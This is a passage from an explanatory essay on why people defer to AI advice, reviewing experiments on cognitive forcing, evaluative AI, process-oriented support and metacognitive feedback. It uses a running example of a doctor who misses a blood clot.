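| Ask for her own answer first | She switches even when she was right and sure of it | She rarely switches from a right answer | She switches mainly when she was unsure |
| Make the wrong answer one that few people reach alone | She follows it about as often | She follows it much less often | She still follows it unless the error is obvious |
| Tell her how often the chatbot is wrong | Little change | Little change | She follows it less when the error rate is high |
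| Raise the reward for a right answer | Little change unless the reward makes her start reasoning | Fewer mistakes, with or without the chatbot | She checks more when checking is worth the effort |

No single row would be decisive. Earlier experiments found that asking people for their own answer first can change how they use advice. People may also move between these states during one session, for instance by checking the first few replies carefully and accepting the rest. Recording what people typed before opening the chatbot and how long they spent on each reply would help identify when that happened.

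The simplest next experiment would separate the bonus from the feedback. If a bonus alone makes people reject more wrong answers, they could already catch the errors but weren't making the effort. If feedback alone does it, they may have learned that the chatbot was unreliable. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should weaken deference based on the chatbot's apparent accuracy, and that surrender still persisted. But there were only six chatbot questions, so someone who opened the chatbot on half of them would have seen about three replies. Suppose she has previously seen chatbots give 19 right answers out of 20, and she now sees one right answer and two wrong ones. If she weighs all 23 equally, she would still expect the chatbot to be right 87% of the time (20 ÷ 23) and would have good reason to keep following it.

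## Designs that try to improve search and reasoning

A bonus and instant feedback made people reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but few workplaces can offer both. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never learn. Designers have therefore tried to change how people receive advice and what they do before accepting it.

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with a cough, a mild fever and a sharp pain when she breathes in. A program reads her notes and suggests pneumonia. In fact she has a blood clot in her lung, which can cause the same symptoms. The best clue is a swollen calf, but it isn't in the notes because nobody has looked at her legs.

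| Design | What happens in the clinic | Step it tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The doctor enters a diagnosis before she sees the program's | Forming her own view |
| Delay or withhold advice | The suggestion appears after 30 seconds, or only if she asks for it | Forming her own view |
| Ask questions | The program asks what else could cause the pain | Thinking of alternatives |
| Evidence for and against | She names a diagnosis and sees which findings support it and which don't | Testing an idea |
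| Support earlier stages | The program gathers the test results and marks the legs as unexamined | Finding evidence |
| Feedback on AI use | She learns that she accepted the last eight suggestions without opening the test results | Deciding how much to leave to the program |

### Thinking before the advice appears

The first two designs are forms of cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, pauses called diagnostic time-outs, and rules that make doctors consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

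*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

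| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, with no detectable difference among its three versions. But it barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, which nearly cancelled the gain.

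Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Similarly, in the earlier nutrition experiment, people caught fewer errors with the explanations they preferred. However, average trust and liking were only slightly lower with forcing, and neither difference was statistically significant. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is a correlation between people's ratings and their performance. The designs may not explain that correlation, because someone who distrusts an AI is likely to reject more of its wrong answers under any design.

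The doctor in the clinic could avoid fixating on the program's answer by giving her own first. But pneumonia is an obvious first guess, so she may well enter it herself and take the program's agreement as confirmation. A 30-second pause doesn't add evidence either, and if she spends it rereading the notes, she still won't learn about the calf.

### Asking the user questions

A question can help the doctor think of something she hasn't considered. If the program asks what else causes pain on breathing in, she may think of a clot and check the woman's legs. But she will probably keep thinking about pneumonia if the program asks how high a fever pneumonia usually causes.

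Zhang and Reicherts describe a chatbot that questioned experienced investors about trades they were planning. It got them to consider points they had neglected, but its questions followed fixed rules and sometimes had little to do with what the investor was thinking. A language model could tailor its questions better, though that doesn't guarantee better decisions.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared questions with five other kinds of support. For each of 20 pairs of meals, their 108 participants chose the meal that would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. They chose first alone, then after seeing an AI's choice, and a third time with one of the six kinds of support.

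People needed help deciding when to follow the AI. When its choice first appeared, they switched to it in 42% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and in 46% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. By the measure that adds the two reliance ratios, they did no better than if they had switched at random.

Chen and colleagues report that written explanations improved accuracy, as did confidence scores for the AI and the participant. A chart comparing the participant's record with the AI's had a borderline effect, and labelled pictures of the food had no detectable effect. Two designs that required more of participants did not detectably improve accuracy. In one, which the researchers call human feedback, participants rated their own confidence and estimated the AI's. In the other, they considered questions that the AI had generated.

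People who gave feedback rated their trust and comfort about a point lower afterwards than people who saw written explanations. The paper's text also reports lower trust among people whom the AI asked questions, but its tables list those figures under the group that saw the performance chart, so this result is uncertain. Lower trust may have been reasonable. For example, one participant found the AI unreliable because it kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate.

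With only 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The support also came after people had already chosen twice, and one participant said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase." A doctor who has already written a prescription may be just as hard to persuade.

### Giving evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that designers of decision tools should often leave out the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most tools work like Bluster, and Miller wants more to work like Prudence. At a talk, three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster.

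Miller's proposal, called hypothesis-driven support or evaluative AI, is based on an account of how people explain what they observe. A doctor, for example, starts from symptoms, thinks of conditions that could cause them, and looks for evidence that separates those conditions. If a program outputs a diagnosis of pneumonia, she also has to explain why the program produced it, and she may fixate on that diagnosis. Under the proposal, the program could narrow the list of likely conditions, but the doctor would choose which to explore and would see the evidence for and against each. Miller intends this for fairly serious, infrequent decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

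Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put a number on each finding, called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 40% of patients with a clot have a swollen calf, compared with 5% of patients whose symptoms have another cause. The weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 8, or about +2.1. If fever is a quarter as common with a clot as with other causes, its weight is about −1.4. If the two findings are independent within each group, together they double the odds of a clot (8 × 0.25). If one in ten such patients has a clot, the findings raise the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and the probability from 10% to about 18%. Another cause is still more likely, but the doctor would be unwise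 to send the woman home without testing for a clot.

The clinician can also discount a finding she knows is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a photograph of skin, which a model might treat as strong evidence but a clinician should ignore. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

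Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half the houses. One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices. The error score in the table is the average squared gap between the probability people gave an answer and the truth (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

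| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence on every price gave the best error score and took no longer. Showing only the evidence behind the recommendation, without the recommendation itself, worked badly, apparently because people couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

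Whether the third design would work better than a plain recommendation elsewhere depends on how often the model is wrong. The design led people to agree with about 21 fewer of every hundred wrong predictions, but to reject about 7 more of every hundred right ones. If those rates held, the two effects would balance when the model was wrong about a quarter of the time (7 ÷ 28). With a more accurate model, people would make fewer mistakes about when to rely on it if they saw only the recommendation.

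The evidence can mislead people too. For one house in a follow-up study, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the true price was high. The doctor could be misled in the same way if the notes didn't mention the calf, because the display would then favour pneumonia and might make that diagnosis look well tested.

A second experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. The error score was 0.230 for participants who could click to see evidence for and against, 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, and 0.200 for those without AI. These differences could be due to chance. The group with the evidence buttons took about 52 seconds per estimate, while the other two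 groups each took about 41. Only 57 of the 91 participants in the evidence group opened evidence about all four people, and most opened both sides within seconds of each other.

The accuracy of the models may explain part of the disagreement. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of the 20 cases, close to the point where the gains and losses in the housing study would balance. Kornowicz also hid the evidence until people asked for it, while Le and colleagues displayed it. Both experiments gave laypeople a fixed set of options, whereas Miller was thinking of experts who generate their own.

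### Supporting earlier stages of the decision

Somebody has to collect this evidence before the doctor can use it. Zhang and Reicherts use the term process-oriented support for tools that help people with the hardest parts of reaching a decision, so that they can reason towards an answer instead of starting with one and reasoning backwards. In the clinic, the program might gather the woman's temperature, oxygen level and recent travel on one screen and mark her legs as unexamined. This addresses poor searching more directly than a pause does, because it shows the doctor where to look next.

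They tested the idea with airline pilots deciding where to divert a flight. The pilots' main difficulty was combining information from several sources, so the tool kept a table up to date and highlighted possible problems at nearby airports. Pilots accepted it better than a tool that only recommended an airport, and they over-relied on it less often. The pilots took about as long with either tool and decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, apparently because they had followed the situation as it developed and didn't need to review the recommendation from scratch.

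Another of their studies used a language model to help people choose investment funds. One version recommended funds and explained why. The other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on what they had missed. People who wrote a plan had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They also seemed to feel more responsible for their decisions, while people who were given recommendations tended to blame the AI for poor results.

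Participants were evenly split over which version they preferred. The recommendations gave them more new ideas, and some found it hard to put their reasoning into words. Comments on a finished plan can also come too late, after people have settled on what to do. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best time to comment may be when someone has a rough idea and is still weighing it. For the doctor, that would be after she thinks of pneumonia but before she orders treatment.

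These results are encouraging, but Zhang and Reicherts are summarising their own research and give no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the results matter in practice. SERA, the assistant that wrote gist or verbatim summaries, also supported an earlier stage. People who used it searched more than the points at stake seemed to justify.

### Feedback on how people use the AI

The remaining design concerns a person's habits over many cases. The 704-person experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* gave people practice in fraction arithmetic, then tested them without AI. The task was meant to teach people to solve such problems alone, so it involved learning rather than decision-making. The chatbot was a tutor, and people did not have to catch its mistakes as they would an adviser's.

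Participants in five groups solved ten practice problems. Four groups had a chatbot that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only if asked. The first group also received short feedback after every problem on how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. The second group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. The third group got both the feedback and the points, the fourth had the chatbot alone, and the fifth had no AI.

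The researchers report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. If someone would otherwise ask for the full answer on 20% of problems, a ratio of 0.47 would lower the odds from 0.25 to about 0.12, so they would ask on about 10.5%. Someone who would otherwise ask on half of the problems would ask on about 32%.

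| Odds ratio (95% interval) | Asking for a full answer | Being right on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.47 (0.22 to 1.00) | 1.51 (0.98 to 2.33) |
| Points | 0.66 (0.31 to 1.40) | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.18) |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, while the points had no detectable effect on either. The average changes were modest. Requests fell from about 16.5% of problems to 11.5%, and scores rose from about 60% to 66%, or about a third of a question on a six-question test. The odds ratios make the effects look larger because they compare the odds for a given person with and without feedback, and people differed greatly. Around 60% never asked for a full answer, so feedback could not reduce their requests.

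The evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers predicted the direction of each effect and used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in that direction. Under the more common two-sided tests, both results for feedback would narrowly miss significance. People who practised with the chatbot and feedback also scored about the same on the test (67%) as people who practised without AI (65%).

The two designs seem to have worked differently. People with points used the chatbot less for all kinds of help, including useful guidance. People with feedback were as likely as the chatbot-only group to ask for at least one full answer. But after asking for one, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

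The researchers call their design metacognitive feedback, but it did not detectably improve how well participants judged their own performance. Participants may simply have taken the feedback as a hint to stop asking for answers.

The doctor could get similar feedback on how often she accepts a diagnosis without opening the test results. It might make her check more, but the fractions experiment can't show whether she would check the right cases. A doctor may also have good reason to ask for a full answer, since her patient needs the correct diagnosis whether or not she could have reached it alone.

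### What the extra effort costs

A 30-second wait per patient would take 20 minutes a day from a doctor who sees 40 patients. Suppose the program is wrong about four of those patients, and the wait lowers her chance of following wrong advice from 64% to 48%, as cognitive forcing did in the meal study. She would avoid about 0.64 mistakes a day, or one for roughly every half hour of waiting. Half an hour is well spent if it prevents a missed clot, but it is a long time to spend preventing a prescription for the wrong cough syrup.

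Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Le and colleagues describe earlier studies in which radiologists who made their own assessment first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

The benefits may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a change that was not statistically significant. But both halves picked the right ingredient much more often when the AI was wrong (up from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the gap in benefit may be smaller than the researchers' summary suggests. Only the half who enjoyed effortful thinking more trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

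In the fractions experiment, people who disliked effortful thinking or doubted their own ability asked for full answers more often. The researchers found no sign that feedback helped these people less than it helped others.

To limit the annoyance, Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The program would need a way to pick those cases, and an obvious one is to use its uncertainty. But if it diagnosed pneumonia with high confidence, the woman's case would go through without a pause. A rule that required a leg examination for unexplained chest pain would catch her case, but someone would have had to think of clots when writing the rule.
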